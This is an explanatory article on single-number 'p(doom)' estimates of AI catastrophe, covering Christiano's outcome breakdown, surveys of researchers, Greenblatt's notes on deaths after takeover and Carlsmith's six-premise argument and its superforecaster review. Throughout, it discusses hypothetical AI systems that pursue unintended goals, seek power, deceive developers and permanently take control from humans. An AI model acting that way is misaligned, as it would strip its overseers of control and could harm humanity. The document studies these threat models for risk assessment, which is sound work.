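# How forecasters and alignment researchers responded to single-number estimates of AI doom

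## What a single doom estimate says and what it leaves open

P(doom) is a person's stated probability, usually given as a percentage, that artificial intelligence leads to catastrophe. Journalists and podcast hosts ask people who work on AI for their estimates, as those people also ask each other, and the answers span the whole scale. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay hostile to the practice, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer long known for warning about AI, at 95–100%, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, and the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. The essay compares this with a room of cardiologists whom nobody would trust because they look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere between 0.1% and 99%.

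People who give a p(doom) are often answering different questions. They seldom say what would count as doom, by when it would have to happen, or what they assume about the AI systems people will have built by then. Their estimates therefore differ partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they mean different things by p(doom). The numbers alone don't show how much of the difference comes from each.

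### Where the phrase came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic, asked in a comment on LessWrong (a forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI) why people had so consistently overestimated it. He suggested that frightening the public might be good marketing. He was referring to the end of the world in general. The following year he used the term about AI, warning that an organisation seeking donations to save the world was a poor source of estimates.

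The phrase appeared again in late 2021, when Rohin Shah used it in a series of written dialogues that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, later published. Shah researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. MIRI dates his exchange with Yudkowsky to 6–14 November. It is unclear whether Shah got the phrase from Tyler, heard it from colleagues in private or came up with it himself.

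The wider public first heard of it after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and especially in 2023, when Hinton and other well-known researchers began to warn about AI in the press. By July of that year, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) was defining it for Australians as a best guess at the likelihood that AI turns on humanity, either of its own accord or because somebody deploys it against people. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* defined it much more narrowly for British readers, as the likelihood that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) kills everyone in the coming decades. A plague that terrorists design with an AI's help could count under the first definition, even if it didn't kill everybody, but not under the second.

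Some speakers state which outcome and what period their estimate covers, though this is still unusual. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction in the next decade above 10%.

### A measure of belief

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly one person believes something, given what that person knows. Cosmos Institute contrasts it with a frequency, using John Graunt's 1662 study of London parish death records as the example. Graunt found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they turned six, and anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. A p(doom) can't be calculated this way because AI has never wiped out humanity, so there is nothing to count.

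Betting is the easiest way to give such a number a meaning. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, describes a spectator who thinks a team has a 20% chance of winning. For that spectator, odds of 4 to 1 are fair, because a £1 bet on the team would win £4 one time in five and lose £1 the other four times, for an average gain of 0.2 × £4 − 0.8 × £1 = £0. This works even if the two teams have never played each other before.

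A person's subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with one another. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and the chance that AI kills everyone can't be higher than the chance that it kills at least half of everyone. This is a weak requirement, since two people can both meet it with estimates of 5% and 95%. According to the explainer, the same person's estimate may also change from one week to the next without new evidence, depending on what they happen to be thinking about.

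The explainer's case for giving a number is that words are vaguer. "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another, and the word hides the difference. This is a good argument for numbers in general but a weaker one for p(doom), because a number makes the likelihood precise while leaving "doom" as vague as before.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another happens. It is written P(A|B) and read "the probability of A given B". Suppose a football club has a 12% chance of reaching the cup final and, if it gets there, a 50% chance of winning. Its chance of winning the cup is 12% × 50%, or 6%. A supporter who says "fifty-fifty" and a bookmaker who says "6%" may agree completely, as long as each knows that the supporter is assuming the club reaches the final and the bookmaker is not.

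### Which doom, by when, and if what

Isaac King made this complaint about p(doom) in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post of January 2024. He listed four things the phrase might refer to:

- the probability that AI kills us within 5–10 years;
- the probability that AI kills us within 80–200 years;
- the probability that we die shortly after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work), given that it arrives;
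- the same probability, given superintelligence instead of AGI.

He estimated that there were about ten more readings. He noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us, and that some people include nuclear war and climate change. The choice of reading also changes what people argue about. If the question covers the next five or ten years, much depends on whether today's kind of language model can become an AGI at all. If it assumes superintelligence, that dispute no longer matters, and people argue instead about how hard it would be to align such a system. Two people who haven't agreed on a reading can argue at length without discussing the point on which they differ.

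King had two further objections, both about persuasion. He argued that explicit probabilities strike most people as odd, and that attaching them to an already odd claim makes both easy to dismiss. Campaigners had alarmed the world about climate change and nuclear war without leading with a percentage. He also thought the phrase had become a badge by which worried people recognise each other and outsiders mock them. King labelled the post speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, and his readers pushed back. One replied that believing AI may well kill everyone is a far stronger badge than any phrase for it. That seems right, and of King's objections, the one about ambiguity holds up best.

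If anything, King understated the ambiguity, because all four of his readings are about death and many people who use the phrase mean something else. Three outcomes need separating.

Extinction means that all humans die. Existential catastrophe is broader. The standard definition, which one of King's readers quoted in the comments on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, covers the annihilation of intelligent life from Earth and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A dictatorship that could never fall would qualify, even with billions of people alive under it. AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human aims govern the world, whether or not people survive. Most writers on the subject would count a lasting takeover as an existential catastrophe, but takeover and extinction are separate outcomes, and either can happen without the other.

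Another reader of King's post gave an example of what happens when people mix these up. Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely take control away from humanity, and neither expects it to kill everyone. Alice counts loss of control as doom and reports 90%. Bob counts only deaths, so he reports 5%, and he adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humanity will probably stay in charge, when he actually expects it to lose control and is willing to accept that to build AI. They disagree about whether losing control is acceptable, but the two numbers make it look like they disagree about what will happen.

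Conversely, two people can give the same figure while expecting different outcomes. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Taboo p(doom)* imagined one person who expects machines to take humans apart for their atoms and another who expects humans to slowly lose influence, though nobody dies and everyone may even live well. Preventing these outcomes would plausibly require different measures.

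How much can the choice of question move the answer? Suppose an engineer, call her Nadia, holds the following beliefs and never changes them. There is a 20% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years and an 80% chance that somebody builds it by 2100. If it happens, there is a 40% chance of a permanent AI takeover, and in half of those cases everyone dies. There is a further 10% chance that no takeover occurs but a small group of people uses the technology to rule for ever. To keep the sums short, let her also think that the outcome follows almost at once, that the odds are the same whether superintelligence comes early or late, and that AI short of superintelligence poses no danger on this scale. Each of her unconditional figures is then a product, as with the football club:

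P(catastrophe by a date) = P(superintelligence by that date) × P(catastrophe | superintelligence)

| What Nadia counts as doom | Within ten years | By 2100 | If anyone builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| AI takeover | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| Existential catastrophe | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Nadia can truthfully tell one interviewer 4% and the next one 50%. A newspaper would call the first figure reassuring and the second terrifying.

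Readers can't work out a forecaster's beliefs from a single doom estimate. Two people can reach the same number while disagreeing about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Suppose both put the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years at 10%. One is certain that superintelligence will arrive in that time and gives it a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The other gives it a 20% chance of arriving in that time and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does.

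Even this table is simpler than the real case, because ordinary words can imply some of the conditions. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the published log of the 2021 exchange, Shah had drafted a summary of Yudkowsky's position, writing that we should expect an existential catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the goals at which AI systems aim their plans. Yudkowsky objected that this sentence ruled out every other way of escaping the danger, and suggested saying instead that we should expect catastrophe "by default". That phrase is also a condition, something like "if nobody does anything much to prevent it", which a percentage alone doesn't express.

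A person's p(doom) may or may not already take other people's views into account. Hinton has put his above 50% based on his own impression of the arguments, and at 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of colleagues who worry less. He could honestly give either as his p(doom). It is also unclear how to count disasters that AI might prevent. A reader of King's post gave a toy example with a 5% chance that AI directly causes an avoidable doom, a 15% chance that it averts one, and a 50% chance that humans bring doom on themselves with or without it. He asked what single figure that comes to, but several can be calculated from those numbers.

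### How forecasters check a probability

Most forecasts can be checked in a routine way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Before anyone can score the forecast, they need a rule for deciding whether it rained, or they could argue indefinitely about drizzle. The rule might be that the answer is yes if the gauge at the town's weather station collects at least 0.2 millimetres between midnight and midnight, and no if it collects less. Forecasters call settling a question by a stated rule and date its resolution.

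Once the question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the result into a score. The best known is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it rains and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it stays dry. An uninformative forecast of 50% every day always scores 0.25.

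Because of the squaring, a forecaster gets her best expected mark by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, her expected mark is 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more impressive, it worsens to 0.25, because her mark on a dry day would be 0.81.

Forecasts have to be tested over a long run, because a single day's outcome proves little. Cosmos Institute describes superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, who give a 17% chance to many different events, roughly 17% of which happen. This record gives an outsider a reason to take their next 17% estimate seriously.

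A p(doom) given alone has no rule for resolving it and, as the same essay points out, no settlement date. Adding both only partly solves the problem. The right-hand column of Nadia's table resolves only if somebody builds superintelligence, and nobody would be left to score the top row if it came true.

Some alignment researchers broke the single doom estimate into parts and published them, so that others could see which outcome or step most affected the total. A number of forecasters set the overall figure aside and wrote narrower questions that would resolve within a few years. Some prominent people decline to give a p(doom) when interviewers ask for one.

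## Estimates split by outcome

In March 2023, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed the doom estimates of people who worry about AI and put Paul Christiano at 10–20%. Christiano had led the work on aligning language models at OpenAI. About a month later, he told the Bankless podcast that there was maybe a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level (Fortune, 2023). He was probably answering two different questions rather than becoming far more pessimistic within weeks.

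Christiano published his estimates in an April 2023 LessWrong post, *My views on "doom"*. He said in the comments that he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. The figures were his best guesses at the time, and his views may have changed since. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted his warning about building superintelligence "without more robust alignment".

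### Christiano's three totals

By "powerful AI" Christiano meant AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a total for each of three bad outcomes, and the parts that make it up:

- **AI takeover, 22%.** There is a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, and a 7% chance that those systems don't, but build smarter AI that eventually does.
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, 20%.** An AI takeover causes this in 11% of cases. The other 9% covers causes such as more destructive war or terrorism, brought on by AI or by the rapid change that follows it.
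- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI, 46%.** This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

The three totals overlap. A takeover that kills most people counts towards both the 22% and the 20%, so Christiano added 9% rather than 20% when he calculated the 46%. The figures are easier to read as mutually exclusive outcomes, as in the table below. Christiano did not state the figures in the second and last rows, which are calculated by subtraction.

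| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| No takeover and most humans survive, but the future is permanently damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Like the imaginary Nadia, Christiano could therefore truthfully answer 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what an interviewer asked. His "50-50" on the podcast is close to the 46%, and the 10–20% on Alexander's list fits the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build, but both matches are guesses.

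More than half of the 46% (24 points) involves no AI takeover. One reader asked Christiano for a short phrase to describe the 46%, since he didn't seem to regard most of it as risk "from AI". "Doom" would be a short label, but most people who hear it won't think of a dystopia in which humans are still in charge.

Journalists kept using the single figure after the post. When the US government made Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute in April 2024, Ars Technica's report introduced him as a researcher known for predicting a 50% chance that AI development ends in "doom". Slashdot excerpted the report in *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*.

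### How precise the figures are

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", which meant they were even rougher than numbers given to one significant figure, where 20% could stand for anything from 15% to 25%. His answers also changed from day to day, usually without new evidence, so he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

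With this much noise, the difference between his 20% and his 22% means nothing. The difference between 11% and 46% is more informative, because the choice of question changes his answer by a factor of four, while the daily swings he described change it by a factor of two. He could have shown the noise directly by following a reader's suggestion to report his average answer and its usual range, such as 50% with a range of 33–66%, instead of his answer that day.

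The figures also assume that people will try to prevent a disaster. One reader put the chance of catastrophe above 95% if attempts to govern AI are absent or ineffective. Christiano replied that if nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he thought the chance that human-built AI takes over would be about 50% instead of 15%. If nobody ever tried, even later on, an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. He doubted that "no effort" is a coherent scenario, because firms would do some of the work anyway to make a good product. But he thought that his 50% and the reader's 95% reflected a real disagreement about whether takeover happens by default. Other researchers have since based whole estimates on what people do.

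### What readers did with the parts

Readers soon noticed that the categories didn't quite fit together. The 46% covers the ten years after powerful AI, but the 22% for takeover, which is included in it, has no stated time limit, and 7 points of that 22% are for takeovers "further down the line". When asked, Christiano said that almost all of the takeover risk falls within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

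Dividing his 11% estimate for takeovers that kill most people by his 22% estimate for any takeover suggests that he thinks half of all takeovers would kill most people. But the 11% counts only deaths within ten years, while the 22% has no time limit. If there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that kills most people later, as one reader supposed for the sake of argument, the share would be 14/22, or 64%.

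The word "most" caused a similar problem. Christiano explained that he meant more than half of humanity. But he described the same 9% in one place as the chance that most humans die without a takeover and in another as "additional extinction probability". He admitted that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two were about equal. So the post gives no separate estimate for someone who defines p(doom) as the chance that AI kills everyone.

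Others turned the list into diagrams. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, collected a flow diagram by Michaël Trazzi and Young's own interactive model. Young liked the diagram but warned that its flows were probably guesses. Anyone drawing one has to guess, because Christiano gave probabilities for the outcomes but didn't always say how one leads to another. For example, he didn't say how much of the probability of death from takeover comes from the 15% and how much from the 7%.

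Despite these gaps, readers learned things from the separate estimates that a single figure would have hidden. One reader, whose own estimate for an irreversibly damaged future was 80–90%, had assumed that Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50%, and found that the two were closer than expected. Another was surprised that the risk of humanity "going crazy" was roughly comparable to the risk of takeover, and pointed out that hardly anyone works on it, so it might be a good place to reduce risk. The reply was that such failures would happen later, when people have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to help them, and would therefore be harder to influence now.

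Christiano's figures also gave a reader something to test other people's estimates against. On the podcast *Doom Debates*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of extinction by 2050 if doom happens at all:

P(extinction by 2050 | doom) = 9% / 12% = 75%

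The reader thought this was much too high and did the same calculation for Christiano. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die and a 46% chance of a ruined future, so the equivalent share is at most 20/46, or 43%. The reader guessed that the true share was below 30%, because most people dying isn't the same as everyone dying, and powerful AI might come too late to kill anyone by 2050. Christiano's total is nearly four times Buterin's, but he expects extinction to make up a much smaller share of it.

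The breakdown is useful here, but only if Christiano and Buterin mean the same thing by doom. Christiano's 46% includes dystopias that kill nobody. If Buterin was thinking mainly of extinction when he said 12%, most of the gap comes from the difference in definition. With the second number, readers can at least ask Buterin which he meant.

One commenter, who offered their own breakdown, had a more basic doubt about how informative explicit probabilities are in this area. They first set aside a 33% chance that events won't fit any of their categories. They gave a tenth of the remaining 67% to catastrophic misuse of AI, and split the rest 40:60 between AI taking over the world and researchers solving alignment first. This comes to roughly 24% for takeover, 31% for doom (takeover plus misuse) and 36% for a good outcome. Many of these numbers were close to Christiano's, which the commenter took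 mostly as a sign of how uninformative such probabilities are.

Christiano largely agreed. He said his numbers added little beyond quantifying a basic stance he could also put in words: AI takeover is a real possibility, a lot will happen within ten years of powerful AI, and the world is fairly robust against extinction but less so against takeover and other failures.

Christiano and the commenter were probably too modest about their numbers. Their estimates of takeover are almost the same, at 24% and 22%, but the commenter gave about 7% to all other kinds of doom, where Christiano gave 24%. The commenter named scepticism about these other risks as the main difference between them. A reader could have seen this from the separate estimates alone, but not from two totals.

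### Asking many people at once

Two years before Christiano's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to collect split estimates from the whole field. He sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity doesn't do enough technical research on AI safety, and how likely the same outcome was because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

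This split is by cause, and the gap between a person's two answers suggests where they think the difficulty lies. Four of the respondents whose comments Bensinger published gave 50% for the second question, but 10%, 15%, 20% and 50% for the first. The one who said 20% explained that a lot depends on how people deploy AI, which didn't seem to count as technical research. Another respondent answered 20% and 90% because they thought enough technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

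The outcome itself remained vague. One respondent complained that "drastically less" could describe either a wonderful future that might have been even better or the destruction of the world, and gave an answer somewhere between the two. Another, who had answered 50%, said it would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Bensinger warned that the medians don't show these differences, and that people's views may have affected whether they replied. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim much like his first question, but only 11 of the 19 comparable respondents (58%) did.

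In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already occurred, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had caused it. They sent the survey to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 answered. The question separates what kind of catastrophe a person expects from how likely they think one is, so an optimist's answers can be compared directly with a pessimist's.

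The survey also asked for the overall probability of such a catastrophe, and the median was 10%. That is lower than either of Bensinger's medians, even though his questions covered only particular causes and this one covered all of them. One person could not consistently give both sets of answers, but the two surveys reached different people and defined the outcome differently. One of the organisers of the 2020 survey pointed out that, based on the wording alone, its result should have been higher than Bensinger's.

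Bensinger later went further with *AI Views Snapshots* (2023), which offered a chart on which people could record their views on many questions at once. He complained that arguments about AI on Twitter tended to be about which tribe someone belonged to. A LessWrong contributor who reviewed these efforts in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025) thought the chart was too complex for anything but a one-off survey. People will only tolerate a couple of questions regularly, which is a large part of why p(doom) is still used.

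### Later breakdowns

Like Christiano, Alexander published his own breakdown after someone misread him. It appeared in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined a point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given how much companies currently do about safety, he gave a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he gave a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential, such as partly misaligned AI or a regime with abhorrent values.

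Alexander didn't add these up, but assuming that AIs past the point of no return do what they want, his total probability of a permanently ruined future is 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%, almost the same as Christiano's 46%. Yet Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20%, while newspapers give Christiano's as 50%, so comparing their headline numbers makes Alexander look much more optimistic. Alexander also admitted that he might be attached to 20% partly because it "doesn't sound too high or too low".

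Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, filled in the part of Christiano's list that had confused readers most. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he supposed that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and asked how many people die. He put extinction, by which he meant that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years, at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expected about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity killed is then

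25% × 100% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

which he rounded to 50%.

Greenblatt's estimate depends mostly on how few resources AIs would need to keep people alive. AIs with total power would expand their industry until it made the Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans, and everyone would die unless the AIs had some reason to prevent it. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive might be enough. Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that they would have one, either because they care slightly about humans or because someone else, perhaps aliens they meet later, would offer them something in exchange. He then allowed a 20% chance that a weak motive wouldn't be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing each other to expand. That leaves about a 70% chance that the AIs would have such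 a motive and that it would be enough. Separately, AIs might kill many people to gain power in the first place.

One commenter shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions and identified a single input that divided them, the probability that the AIs would care about humans even a little. Greenblatt put it at 85%, and the commenter put it at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argued that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care about humans for their own sake, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. Another writer, in a longer response, put expected deaths after a takeover at around 89%. The dispute is still unsettled.

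Greenblatt's 50% agrees with Christiano's figures. Christiano put the chance of takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, and he said that his chance of most people dying was close to the share of people he expected to die. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Christiano, like Greenblatt, thought that human survival after a takeover would depend mainly on AIs caring a small amount about people.

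Greenblatt wrote that moving the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much, because humanity would have lost control of its future either way. Christiano said that whether everyone dies matters but makes little difference to his own priorities. People deciding what to work on need to know how a takeover would happen and where someone could prevent it. Joe Carlsmith tried to capture this by splitting the risk into six premises.

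## Estimates built from a chain of steps

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, when he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. Whereas Christiano split his estimate by possible outcome, Carlsmith followed one route to disaster and estimated how likely each step was, given the ones before it.

On this route, people build AI systems that plan ahead, and some of those systems end up with goals that nobody intended. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the systems try to get it, and eventually humans lose control for good. Carlsmith estimated only the chance of this happening by 2070, so his total excludes cases where people misuse AI to start a war or set up a dictatorship. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to find out whether he was right.

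### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith shortened to "APS". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans (agentic planning). They also understand reasonably well what they could do if they gained power over people (strategic awareness).

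Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
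| 4. Some APS systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is the same as for the football club's chance of winning the cup, with more rounds:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1 and 2) × … × P(6|1 to 5) ≈ 5%

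The later figures are conditional, so they are easy to misread as overall probabilities. The 40% in step 5 is Carlsmith's probability that AI takes over if power-seeking by AI systems has already caused $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thought things would look dire by then, but that people might still recover.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure and found step 3 especially hard to judge. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and don't directly control or understand the goals that result. But developers would be looking for deception, testing would reveal many problems, and lawsuits and regulation would discourage companies from releasing a system they didn't trust. For step 4, he expected smaller accidents to give people a warning, but doubted that every company and country would be careful enough to act on it.

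Joe Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he used low and high estimates for every step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities, two of them anonymously. Even with the question split into six steps, their totals ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to at least 77%. Seven were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it.

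The separate steps did show why they disagreed. The lowest total came from the philosopher David Thorstad, though he thought powerful AI was likely and gave step 1 a 75% probability, higher than Carlsmith's. His total was tiny because he was sceptical that AI systems would seek power by default (step 3, 0.1%) and that humanity would lose power permanently (step 5, 0.5%).

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them, including ten the company classed as AI experts, answered questions about it on their own in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and the group made its final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the final medians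 with Carlsmith's own figures.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
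| The six figures multiplied | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure reported | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Their final figures for these steps multiply to a 42% chance that people would have strong reasons to build these systems and no easy way to make them safe, compared with his 21%.

The whole gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' comes from the last three steps, where his probabilities multiply to 25% and theirs to 0.5%. Step 5 contributes most, because he gave it eight times the probability they did. Steps 4 and 6 each widen the gap by a factor of about two and a half. So the main dispute is over whether people could contain the damage once AI systems started seeking power.

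Carlsmith objected that step 6 is largely a question of ethics, and that he had little reason to defer to forecasters on it. This is fair, since a good record of predicting events doesn't make someone a better judge of whether a future run by AI systems would be worth having. But replacing the superforecasters' 40% for this step with his 95% only raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

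The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret because multiplying the medians for each step doesn't give the median of the forecasters' own totals. The final group reported 1% overall, five times the product of their medians, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the chain made them too optimistic. In the first round, the reported figure was lower than the product, at 0.3% compared with 0.9%.

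Individual answers are better evidence. About half of the 21 people gave overall estimates that matched the product of their own figures, but a few were far off. One AI expert's six figures multiply to about 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but their overall estimate was 5%. They may have been thinking of other routes to disaster, or may not have believed the product of their own figures.

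The group also gave a higher answer when the question was worded differently. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1%, though this question allowed 130 more years and didn't require any particular route to catastrophe.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far their skill extends to questions this distant, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. But he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried.

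### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had already named the main objection to this kind of estimate, the multiple-stage fallacy. In the best-known example, from 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

The objection covers three mistakes. When judging a step, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. They may avoid very high probabilities, so each added step lowers the total. They may also forget that an event can happen without every listed step.

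The second mistake is the easiest to see in numbers. If all six steps have the same probability, the total is that probability to the sixth power:

- at 90% each, 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%;
- at 80% each, 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%;
- at 60% each, 0.6⁶ ≈ 5%.

A person who finds every step "pretty likely" could choose any of these. Changing every answer from 80% to 90%, a difference few people could defend, doubles the final estimate. The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%.

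The first mistake is subtler and can do even more damage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world turns out to be careless about AI and a 50% chance that it turns out to be careful. In a careless world, each of six safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. Before anyone knows which world they are in, every safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the right answer is

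50% × 0.9⁶ + 50% × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

The first figure is too low because each failure is evidence that the next safeguard will fail too. Once one safeguard has failed, the world is probably a careless one, and the chance that the second fails rises from 50% to 82%. By the sixth, it is nearly 90%. Similarly, once Trump had got through three stages of his campaign, he had shown that the usual reasons for expecting him to fail didn't apply to him, so he would probably get through the rest.

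Multiplying the six probabilities is valid as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account. Some LessWrong users have complained that others use the fallacy's name to dismiss any estimate with stages, without showing which figure is wrong.

Carlsmith discussed all three problems in his report. He pointed out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't prove that another is better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, which is again about 5%. He also rewrote it to estimate the chance that humanity avoids this catastrophe, and got about 95%. These checks are weak because he chose the new figures to be consistent with the old ones and, as he admitted, was already used to thinking in six steps.

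He was more open about the third problem. A catastrophe of this kind can happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on his total estimate. He would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for the routes it leaves out.

This correction was larger for the reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. His probabilities for the six steps were all high and multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

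Bias can also make estimates too high. When Carlsmith shared his draft, Bensinger objected that being about 95% sure that no such catastrophe would happen seemed like an awful lot of confidence. A forecaster replied that good forecasters commonly break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. He added that a list of several routes to disaster, none of them too improbable, can just as easily persuade people that disaster is very likely.

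### Many ways to fail, or many ways to survive

Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, reviewed the report and gave the highest total of the twelve. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low". He replaced the six steps with three. He gave 85% to the first premise and, if it holds, 95% to something like the third. If both hold, he gave a 95% chance that the deployed systems would cause an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 77%, which he regarded as a minimum.

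Soares's main objection was to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which disaster requires six things to go wrong and humanity survives if any one of them goes right. Soares thought that survival requires many things to go right, so a single failure is enough for disaster. Under this structure, if survival depends on six things that are each 80% likely, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving and a 74% chance of disaster.

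He also expected the same incompetence at every stage. He thought a badly organised world could fail at alignment even if the problem weren't very hard, and would waste any warnings it got. Besides, he expected few AI systems to be capable enough to cause a frightening disaster but still weak enough for people to stop.

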